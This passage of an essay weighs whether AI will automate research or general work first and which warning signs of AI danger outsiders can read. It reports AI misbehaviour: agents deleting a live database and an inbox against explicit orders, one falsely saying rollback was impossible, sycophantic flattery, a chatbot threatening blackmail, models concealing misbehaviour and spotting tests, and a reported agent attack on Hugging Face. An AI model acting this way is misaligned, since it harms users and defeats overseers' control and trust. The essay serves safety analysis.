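# Warning Signs of AI Danger: Automated Science First or General Agents First

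## The two orderings

AI systems already do some of the work of scientists and office staff, and people who study the dangers of more capable AI disagree about which kind of work AI will largely take over first. In the science-first ordering, AI automates most research, including research on AI itself, before it can do most other work. In the generality-first ordering, capable general agents spread to consumers and workplaces before AI has automated most research. The order may determine who sees warning signs, which in this debate are observable events or measurements that give reason to expect serious danger from more capable AI. If a popular office agent deletes its users' records, thousands of people outside the company that built it will know, but if a research agent deletes records inside an AI company, perhaps only a few employees will know unless the company tells someone.

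An agent is an AI system that works on a person's behalf and acts on its own for a considerable time. A program that takes an instruction, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question is not. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) links the boom in coding agents to a steep rise in the length of task that models can finish alone (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such agents). A general agent can work like this across many occupations, for example by searching the web, filling in forms and operating office software.

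A frontier AI company trains the most capable AI models of its time. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, apply the term to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. An internal model is one that such a company uses itself but does not offer to outsiders. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed generally meant a model that a company withholds from the public and customers, though not necessarily from governments. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best public one.

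*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists several stages of AI research and development (R&D): choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and gathering data), running them and analyzing the results. Automating AI research means having AI systems do a growing share of this work. It can range from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out every stage. Unlike automating accounting, for example, automating AI research might speed itself up, because each model helps to build a more capable successor. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

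### Ability and access

People arguing about the two orderings often confuse which abilities AI gains first with who gets to use the new systems first, but these are separate questions. A company could build an automated scientist and sell it to everyone the same week, or build a general assistant and keep it for its own staff.

| | Outsiders can use it | Only its maker can use it |
|---|---|---|
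| AI that does research | Commercial agents that improve small language models | Research agents at work inside Anthropic |
| AI that does general work | Assistants for homes and offices | GPT-4 in the months before its release |

Some science is already being automated in the open. Clark describes a test in which agents train small language models, which anyone can download, to score better on standard benchmarks. By April 2026 the best agents, which ran on models then on public sale, scored between 25 and 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for skilled human researchers. The task is a modest piece of AI research, and outsiders could run the test themselves. In mathematics, a team used one of Google's Gemini models on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which the team thought interesting.

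Anthropic has automated research internally on a much larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites the company's report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. Outsiders know the figure because Anthropic chose to publish it.

General AI is most familiar as assistants that draft letters or fill in spreadsheets for paying customers, but companies sometimes hold back general systems too. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. A company might also have commercial reasons to keep a general system internal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that runs a highly capable system on detailed user data to find out what keeps users engaged. One of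 the researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. In that case the public would get general agents, but the companies would keep stronger ones for internal use.

In practice, research ability and private access tend to go together. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and a fifth expected public release. The reasons for keeping them internal were mostly commercial. Twelve interviewees thought a company would not want to speed up its competitors, and ten pointed to scarce computing power, which a company can use for its customers or its own experiments. But ten also said that AI companies depend on investment and revenue, which favors release. The sample is small and self-selected (25 of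 the 182 people invited in the summer of 2025 accepted), so the reasons are probably more informative than the proportions.

People who fear the science-first ordering therefore usually fear research ability combined with private access, and some people take comfort in the generality-first ordering on the assumption that access will be public. If laws or market pressure forced developers to release their research models, the public would see much more of a science-first world, even though the order of abilities had not changed.

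### From takeoff speeds to automated science

The contrast grew out of an older dispute about how fast AI would advance. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) considered whether AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it through a small group's sudden breakthrough or through accelerating progress across the broader economy or a large firm. Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argued for gradual acceleration, which he called slow takeoff. His test for slow takeoff was whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

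World output now doubles about every 25 years, as Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is annual growth of a little under 3 per cent. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. So Christiano was predicting a period of obviously faster growth before anything more extreme happened.

He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and that the slightly worse one would itself transform the economy. The transformation should therefore begin before the most dangerous systems exist.

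Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, disputed the second step in a long written exchange with Christiano in September 2021. He argued that a precursor may contain most of the technology and have almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's influence on the planet. Christiano had anticipated this example in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers do select for it, so usefulness should rise more smoothly in AI. Yudkowsky did not accept that this difference was enough to make smooth progress the default expectation again.

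He also doubted that an early warning, if one existed, could show up in the economy. He thought regulation and institutional inertia held back most industries far more than a lack of intelligence did. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then wait much longer for permission to sell it. He therefore expected world output to stay near its trend until catastrophe. In one of his sketches, a laboratory uses an AI system on a dozen internal experiments, and each version then helps to build the next. Meanwhile, the staff debate whether to alert an outsider and decide against it. He described this science-first ordering with private access years before companies had agents that could do the work.

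Christiano's position does not fit neatly into the generality-first ordering. He too expected AI to automate AI research, but gradually, and he counted hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on that goal among the signs the world would see. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether large visible effects must come before danger.

Five years later, the evidence doesn't fully fit either view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that AI's measured contribution to GDP remains small relative to its measured capabilities. It cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. Yudkowsky would have expected this, but the investment looks more like Christiano's forecast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*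 that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. GDP may be a poor measure of AI's effects, since it misses much of what people gain from cheap or free chatbots.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, turned the discussion from speed to kinds of ability. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2021) coined the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. He wanted to avoid arguments about "artificial general intelligence", because he thought something narrower, which need not be able to drive a lorry, would be enough to change the world. Human minds are the scarce input to innovation. If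 software could replace them, it could copy itself, and the copies could find cheaper ways to run still more copies. Such systems might also acquire objectives that their designers never intended, or produce weapons that people could misuse.

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky wrote that it would be "polite" of AI to take the jobs of truck drivers and assembly workers first, then teachers, then doctors and lawyers, and scientists last, which would give society plenty of notice. He did not think anyone could count on this, since AI has never followed the order of difficulty for humans. For example, computers beat every human at chess long before they could reliably tell photos of dogs from photos of cats.

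### Whether research can come first

The fullest argument that AI will be polite in roughly Karnofsky's sense is *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett published in 2025 through Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They reject the view that AI will automate science first and then everything else, mainly because research jobs require much more than abstract reasoning. They took 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. A language model sorted tasks across 12 research occupations, with similar results. An AI that could do all the work in these jobs would need to operate computers,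 work with teams, keep long projects on course and manipulate physical objects, and well before that point it could do a large share of ordinary jobs.

Their economic argument supports the same conclusion. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI companies should earn more by automating ordinary work. They estimate that research spending accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 per cent annual growth in American labour productivity between 1988 and 2022.

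Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automated AI research could produce runaway progress on its own, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually stops progress, however much there is of the other. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research. In American manufacturing the value for labour and capital is about 0.7, and Epoch AI calculates that at this level a software-only acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI's effects will be "diffuse and salient". They expect waves of automation to visibly displace workers in many industries and change public opinion before AI speeds up science very much.

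Critics replied that AI research may be an exception. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so even expensive artificial workers would pay for themselves there first. In research, one very good idea can make up for many bad ones, so a brilliant but unreliable system would be more useful there than in surgery. Few regulations would prevent the automation of AI research, and AI companies know their own work better than any other. The critics added that economic value may be the wrong way to predict what gets automated first, because a government competing with its rivals might put AI, chip design and military research ahead of consumer welfare. A separate objection was that Erdil and Barnett treat a job as either automated or not, and so say little about people and AI doing research together.

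Chan, Winter and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, make a similar case for the exception. They argue that AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and would give a company a large competitive edge if automated. They report that the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023.

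Much of the disagreement, I think it is fair to say on the critics' behalf, hangs on the word "research".

The medical scientist is a good example for Erdil and Barnett because so much of that job happens at a laboratory bench, while an AI researcher works almost entirely at a keyboard. The argument is strong against the idea that AI will automate all of science before ordinary work, but much weaker against the idea that it will automate AI research first, which is all that recursive self-improvement requires.

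The researcher Daniel Paleka holds nearly the reverse of their view. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), he notes that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate the job of AI researcher. Because so much effort already goes into that job, no easy gains remain, and automation there should advance steadily. Other occupations lag partly because nobody has tried very hard to automate them. Once companies have automated their own research, they can turn to jobs such as teaching or fiction writing, where the change would be abrupt. Paleka also expects a period in which public models perform well below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best engineers are working on automating AI research.

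In a companion note, Paleka distinguishes four levels at which to measure automation, namely the model, the individual researcher, the AI company and the whole economy. He considers the company the most informative because it knows its bottlenecks, can record what its researchers do and train models to do the same, and can move resources to whatever speeds it up. Economy-wide figures depend heavily on abilities that don't speed up AI research, so if he is right, Christiano's test measures automation at the wrong level.

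Paleka offers this as a guess from 2025, when he thought coding agents were almost the only competent agents. He also allows that companies will automate other work to raise capital or earn money, and this exception may be larger than he makes it sound. Ten of the people Field and colleagues interviewed described this financial pressure. The stronger it is, the sooner teachers and office workers will encounter capable agents, and the closer the world will be to what Erdil and Barnett expect.

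### The mixture in late 2026

Neither ordering fits late 2026 neatly. More than a billion people use AI, and the public can buy general agents. At the same time, frontier AI companies use stronger internal models for research, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the companies' acknowledgements that their most capable agents are the ones they use internally. At Anthropic, Claude models led under 1 per cent of AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising at a high level. People there and at other companies still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

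The internal systems are also general-purpose. OpenAI, as quoted by Chan, Winter and colleagues, reports that it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, technical and non-technical. So research ability and general ability have developed largely in the same models, and the clearer division is between the systems companies use internally and those the public can use. Anyone who judges AI by the agents on sale is judging systems that trail the best internal ones by a margin only the companies can measure directly.

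## What makes a warning sign legible

People outside the frontier AI companies cannot examine the best internal models, so they have to judge the danger from whatever signs reach them. Harms, forecasts and benchmark scores do not always give reason to expect serious danger from more capable AI, though people easily mistake them for warning signs.

Harm that AI causes today is not necessarily a sign of greater danger to come. Criminals use AI to write scams and to make intimate images of people without their consent. These crimes do real damage to their victims but are weak evidence about whether people could control a much more capable system. An agent that tries and fails to break into a stranger's computer might hurt nobody, but the attempt would still be a good reason to worry about its successors.

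Forecasts about AI can be very sensitive to wording. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine learning conferences. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave even odds of this happening within 121 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked about every task instead, and their combined forecast gave even odds within 44 years. A commenter on the essay suspected that much of the gap arose because the first group had just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated and felt bound to give a later date for all occupations.

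A benchmark score, which measures how well a system does on set tasks, becomes a warning sign only when someone can connect those tasks to a danger. Sometimes the connection is easy to see. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and attackers need that skill as much as defenders do. Other results mean less than they seem to. Yudkowsky argues that when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could play chess without techniques that generalise to other problems. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in the real world.

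A warning shot is a warning sign in which the dangerous behaviour itself occurs, in a limited real incident. For example, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from a supposedly secure internal environment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking), uses the phrase for something larger, a limited disaster that would serve as a "Chernobyl moment". But a warning shot need not be a disaster, because an agent that steals passwords shows the dangerous behaviour just as clearly even if its owners catch it within the hour.

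### Warnings from weak systems

In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that if alignment is a real problem, we are likely to see warning shots from agents that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. A weak agent is bad at predicting when people will catch it, and people can easily correct it when they do. So if alignment methods are failing, the failures should appear first in agents that cannot yet do much damage. Such agents might lie, break out of contained environments, take resources without permission or tamper with their reward signals. Carlsmith also counted misbehaviour that researchers deliberately provoke in contained tests as warning shots. These tests do produce warning signs, but I would keep the term "warning shot" for real incidents because outsiders can dismiss a staged result more easily.

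Carlsmith cautioned that warnings help only if time remains to use them. Early warnings are easier to contain and give everyone longer to understand what went wrong. If very capable agents followed soon after the first serious warning, perhaps because AI had taken over much of the work of improving AI, researchers and policymakers could use little of the evidence in time. Some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be made quickly, but finding an alignment method that works probably takes longer.

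He also expected warnings to become rarer as AI systems become more strategic, even if alignment has not improved. A capable agent can work out what its overseers want to see and predict which misbehaviour they would catch. Its good behaviour might then persuade people that they had solved the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from a lack of intelligence. Training can make this worse, because developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. Carlsmith thought the period of open misbehaviour might be very short or might never happen, because an agent that understands why power is useful probably also understands why it should avoid getting caught.

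Recent tests partly support this second caution. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A fall in observed misbehaviour could therefore come from better alignment or better concealment, and outsiders who see only the fall cannot tell which. These findings don't prove that any model is hiding a plan.

### Whether there will be a fire alarm

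People may not act on even a clear sign if they are afraid of looking foolish. Yudkowsky's essay starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not react or report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when seated with two actors who feigned indifference. Each person looked to the others for signs of alarm, but the others were trying to look calm.

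Yudkowsky argues that smoke seeping into a room is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, since many alarms are false. The alarm still gets people to leave, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. Philosophers call this common knowledge. He predicts that nothing short of a working AGI will create this kind of common knowledge about AI. He expects earlier warning signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

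Yudkowsky's reasons are mostly historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to a discovery can be this wrong, outsiders have little hope of seeing it coming. Yudkowsky thought most people outside Fermi's project would still have called a reactor decades away while one was running. Leading AI researchers had written that they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with their current tools, or once their work stopped feeling difficult. Yudkowsky thought neither would happen until the very end.

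At a conference, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI could not manage within two years. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off, but after a silence only two ventured answers. One answer was a score of 80 or 90 per cent on a test of common-sense reading, where the best result was then between 50 and 60 per cent. Within months a system scored about 70 per cent, still below the score the panelist had ruled out. The panel's hesitation suggests that its confidence about the distant future did not rest on a detailed model of progress.

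Katja Grace (2021), who led the survey of conference presenters, replied in *Beyond fire alarms*. She tentatively accepts that fear of looking scared makes people slower to react, but doubts that alarms solve this, for fires or for anything else. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant among calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. Grace thinks that when people do leave, it is often because an authority orders them out or the noise is unbearable. Sometimes the alarm also gives them something to cite besides their own fear. Other evidence can do this too, to varying degrees. Someone who worries about AI can cite a startling new model, or the median machine learning researcher's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that the technology destroys the world or does something equally bad.

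Grace adds that societies have taken many dangers seriously without any single alarm. Concern about the ozone layer began with small groups, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. A few biologists worried about early recombinant DNA experiments, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them to the end. Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not work like an alarm, since Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. Grace advises reading the evidence as it accumulates and correcting for one's own reluctance to look afraid.

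Later events partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics objecting, shortly before AGI, that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how much danger this implies. But concern about advanced AI has become much more respectable without any alarm, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*. I find Grace's account of how opinion changes more convincing, but gradual persuasion takes time. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about it only in the 1980s.

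Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone should do when they hear it, and can do so without looking frightened because there is no fire yet. "If-then" commitments, in which an AI company promises a particular response if its model reaches a particular threshold, apply the same idea. The threshold is hard to choose, however. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains hard to judge when a model is likely enough to undermine human control to justify compulsory measures.

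### Five tests

A warning sign is most useful to the public and to governments when it passes five tests:

1. Outsiders can see it.
2. They can trace it to AI, and rule out human error, ordinary software faults or a hoax.
3. They can check it without taking a company's word for it.
4. They can recognise that it bears on larger dangers.
5. They know that others have seen it too.

Legible evidence is evidence that outsiders can see, trace, check and recognise in this way. I added the test of shared knowledge because of Yudkowsky's argument, since people may fully understand a sign and still keep quiet about it. If Grace is right, though, a sign can partly pass this test, and the same is true of the others. Three hard cases show how a sign can pass some tests and fail others.

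| | A chatbot's viral outburst | A steep capability curve | Deception in a staged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| See it | Yes | For public models | If the testers publish |
| Trace it to AI | Yes, unless someone faked it | Yes | Yes, though the staging may have contributed |
| Check it | Until the company changes the system | Specialists can, for public models | Only with access to the model and the method |
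| Recognise the larger danger | Poorly | Only with further argument | Specialists can, but others may see a contrivance |
| Know that others have seen it | Yes | Mostly among specialists | Mostly among specialists |

According to Bengio and colleagues, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Anyone can understand these words and share a screenshot of them, and other users can try to provoke the same response, but it is much less clear what the threats mean. The company did not intend them, so they are some evidence that developers do not fully control what they train, though Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow more harmful behaviour. Most people who see the screenshot will probably conclude only that the product is unpleasant. The company can respond by suppressing the language, which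 may do nothing about the underlying fault.

Specialists can learn much more from a capability curve, though it is much less striking to everyone else. Bengio and colleagues report that coding agents can reliably finish some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Outsiders can repeat such measurements on public models, but for internal models they depend on what companies disclose. Customers pay for ability, so an investor may welcome a curve that alarms a safety researcher. Reading the curve as a warning requires arguing that the trend will continue and that the extra ability will be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

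A staged test can come closest to the behaviour that worries Carlsmith, but few people outside the field will hear of it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Other researchers can repeat an experiment like this if they have the model and the method, but a company that finds something similar in an internal model may be the only one able to check. Sceptics can object that the researchers set the model up to misbehave, and they will sometimes be right, because an artificial situation may provoke behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use. A test can also make a model look safer than it is, since a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

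### The evidence dilemma

None of these three signs passes every test, and governments will often have to decide on evidence that is no better. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. An earlier edition of their report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), illustrated the risk of waiting by warning that a sudden leap in ability could make mitigation impossible.

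The dilemma is sharpest for dangers that nobody has yet seen. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence about AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but for risks that depend on future abilities, researchers must rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Even a careful survey ages quickly. The second edition of theirs, released in February 2026, used evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

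One response is to demand more proof before regulating. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They add that calls for "evidence-based policy" have been used as a delaying tactic before, for example over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They want regulation to begin by helping people identify and study AI risks, and they set out 15 goals for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise recommends mechanisms that generate evidence actively and often. This makes the dilemma much less severe, because a rule that requires a company to disclose test results is a fairly small burden if the danger turns out to be small. Requiring disclosure works less well if Carlsmith is right about strategic systems, which may leave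 little misbehaviour to find.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues against waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe, though it accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. It still defers risks that would require abilities not yet on the horizon, because mitigations are much easier to design once it is clear how those abilities will arise. It expects researchers to foresee such risks before they materialise, as long as safety research speeds up along with AI development.

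That may be a reasonable bet for a developer, which can watch its own models as they improve. A government that deferred the same risks would rely on signs that outsiders can read. It would also need enough reaction time, the time between a warning sign becoming legible to outsiders and the danger it warns of.

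## Failures of widely used agents as warnings

Outsiders can't respond to a warning sign until they understand it, so the ordering that produces clear signs sooner gives them longer to act. The usual argument that the generality-first ordering does this has four premises: wide use exposes faults that developers miss; outsiders can trace those faults to AI and check them, because they have the product themselves; the faults of weak systems resemble the dangerous faults of stronger ones; and people who have watched an agent misbehave take larger dangers more seriously. If any of these is false, wide use could produce many incidents that give little warning.

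### Gradual release

AI companies have their own version of the argument, which they call iterative deployment. A company releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what goes wrong with one to make the next safer. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to imagine AGI arriving in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from real use of the current one.

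OpenAI adds that release gives society time to adapt. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI abilities without changing which abilities exist or how far they spread. One of their historical examples is pedestrian deaths in Britain, which rose with the motor car and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. They think adaptation sometimes happens spontaneously but usually takes planning, so exposure to a danger is only a first step.

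Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's March 2025 statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Lawyers have since attacked the policy more directly. In a suit over another user's death, described by the Tech Justice Law Project, the complaint accuses OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market and learning from what happened to the public. This is a strong objection to who is harmed in gathering the evidence, though it seems to imply that release does produce evidence.

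OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may eventually limit some systems to trusted users or controlled settings. If it restricts its most capable models this way, the public will stop learning from releases around the time when the lessons matter most.

### What users found and tests missed

In April 2025, wide use exposed a fault that OpenAI's own checks had missed. The company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good, though none of them measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it in a trial seemed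 to like it.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. Users, AI experts and former executives complained widely, according to VentureBeat (2025), and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and no laboratory could assemble that many testers.

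But the people in the trial were also real users, and they had approved. Flattery pleases the person who receives it, so the fault may have become obvious only once people could compare their conversations in public. If so, public discussion mattered as much as the number of users in exposing the fault.

A harder objection to the premise about exposure is that public products have safeguards, which may hide what a model would do without them. Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons to think that safeguards are unreliable. Some developers release models without them. Small teams can cheaply remove them from any model if they have its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and users find prompts that bypass them. So outsiders sometimes see unguarded behaviour, but the first two reasons mostly apply to models that anyone can download, which are rarely the most capable.

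Before releasing its strongest models, a company can start learning about their failures by using them internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and then restored limited internal access. It considers this a success for iterative deployment, and for its engineers it probably was. But the public never used the model without the added safeguards, and knows about the failures only because OpenAI chose to describe them.

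### Confessions, logs and disputed causes

A failure in a public product is usually easy to trace to AI but can be hard to explain. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Although he had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

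Lemkin noticed the loss himself and posted screenshots. Replit responded within days, faster than most government inspectors would have. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to SFist (2025), offered a refund. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate live databases from development ones, make lost data easier to restore, and build a mode in which the agent could only plan.

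When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked and committed a "catastrophic failure", a phrase Fortune (2025) put in its headline. But a language model can produce a fluent confession whatever the real cause was. This agent had also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, which he found was wrong when he recovered the data by hand.

Much the same thing happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, but on her much larger real inbox it began deleting messages and kept going after she told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut it down.

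Yue thinks the inbox was too big. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that an agent compresses the contents of its working memory when that memory fills up, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost in the process. But SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the agent's reply when she asked whether it remembered the instruction: "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". If the instruction was gone, the agent was probably just agreeing with an angry user. The confession is the least reliable evidence in the story, and getting much better evidence would require the agent's logs.

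Harm in a private conversation is even harder to check. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide that spring of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his "suicide coach". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and the parents say the company detected how serious the conversations were but failed to act. In response, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards in long conversations and easier access to emergency services.

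OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company says that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Outsiders cannot settle this without the transcripts. OpenAI (2025) filed these under seal, and the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed. A lawsuit may therefore let the public check evidence that ordinary use could never provide, but only slowly.

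Adam Raine died less than three weeks before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, as the legal magazine Lawdragon (2026) points out. The update's fault was widely noticed but lasted only a few days, and he died before the update was released. The far graver failure that the Raines allege came earlier, and the public heard about it some four months after his death.

### What incident counts measure

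Single cases may mislead, so several organisations try to count incidents. The best-known list is the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced repository of media reports (Booth, 2026). It lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 (Stanford HAI, 2026).

Daniel Atherton, who compiles the database's quarterly summaries, counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026 in one *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) and 148 from May to July in a later one (2026). Going by the entry numbers, 109 were added from February to April.

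The rise in recorded failures does not necessarily mean that danger is growing. More people now use AI, so the failure rate per user might have fallen even as the total rose. Journalists also write more about AI than they used to, and they prefer stories with a famous or sympathetic victim. Editors' choices affect the count too. Atherton looked into AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo, then worked backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

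Incidents are also recorded late. Yue's inbox incident happened on 23 February, but its entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542* (2026), is dated 18 June. Another entry from the summer of 2026 records a wrongful arrest in 2021. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions, so the latest year's count is nearly always lower than it will eventually be.

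Definitions matter too. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that draws on news articles and includes "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. An article about possible misuse of AI for espionage can therefore enter the monitor even if nobody has been hurt.

Few of the 148 entries on Atherton's list describe an agent defying its own user, as Yue's did. Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, and only 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Several of those 11 describe people misusing AI. For instance, one user reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

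Incident databases omit failures that nobody reports, such as when a user restores a deleted folder from a backup and never mentions that an agent deleted it, or when an AI company keeps an internal failure quiet. They will therefore tend to make a world with many public agents look more dangerous than a world with a few secret ones, regardless of which is more dangerous. They can support the claim that wide use makes failures visible, but we cannot use them to compare the two orderings.

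### Which faults grow with ability

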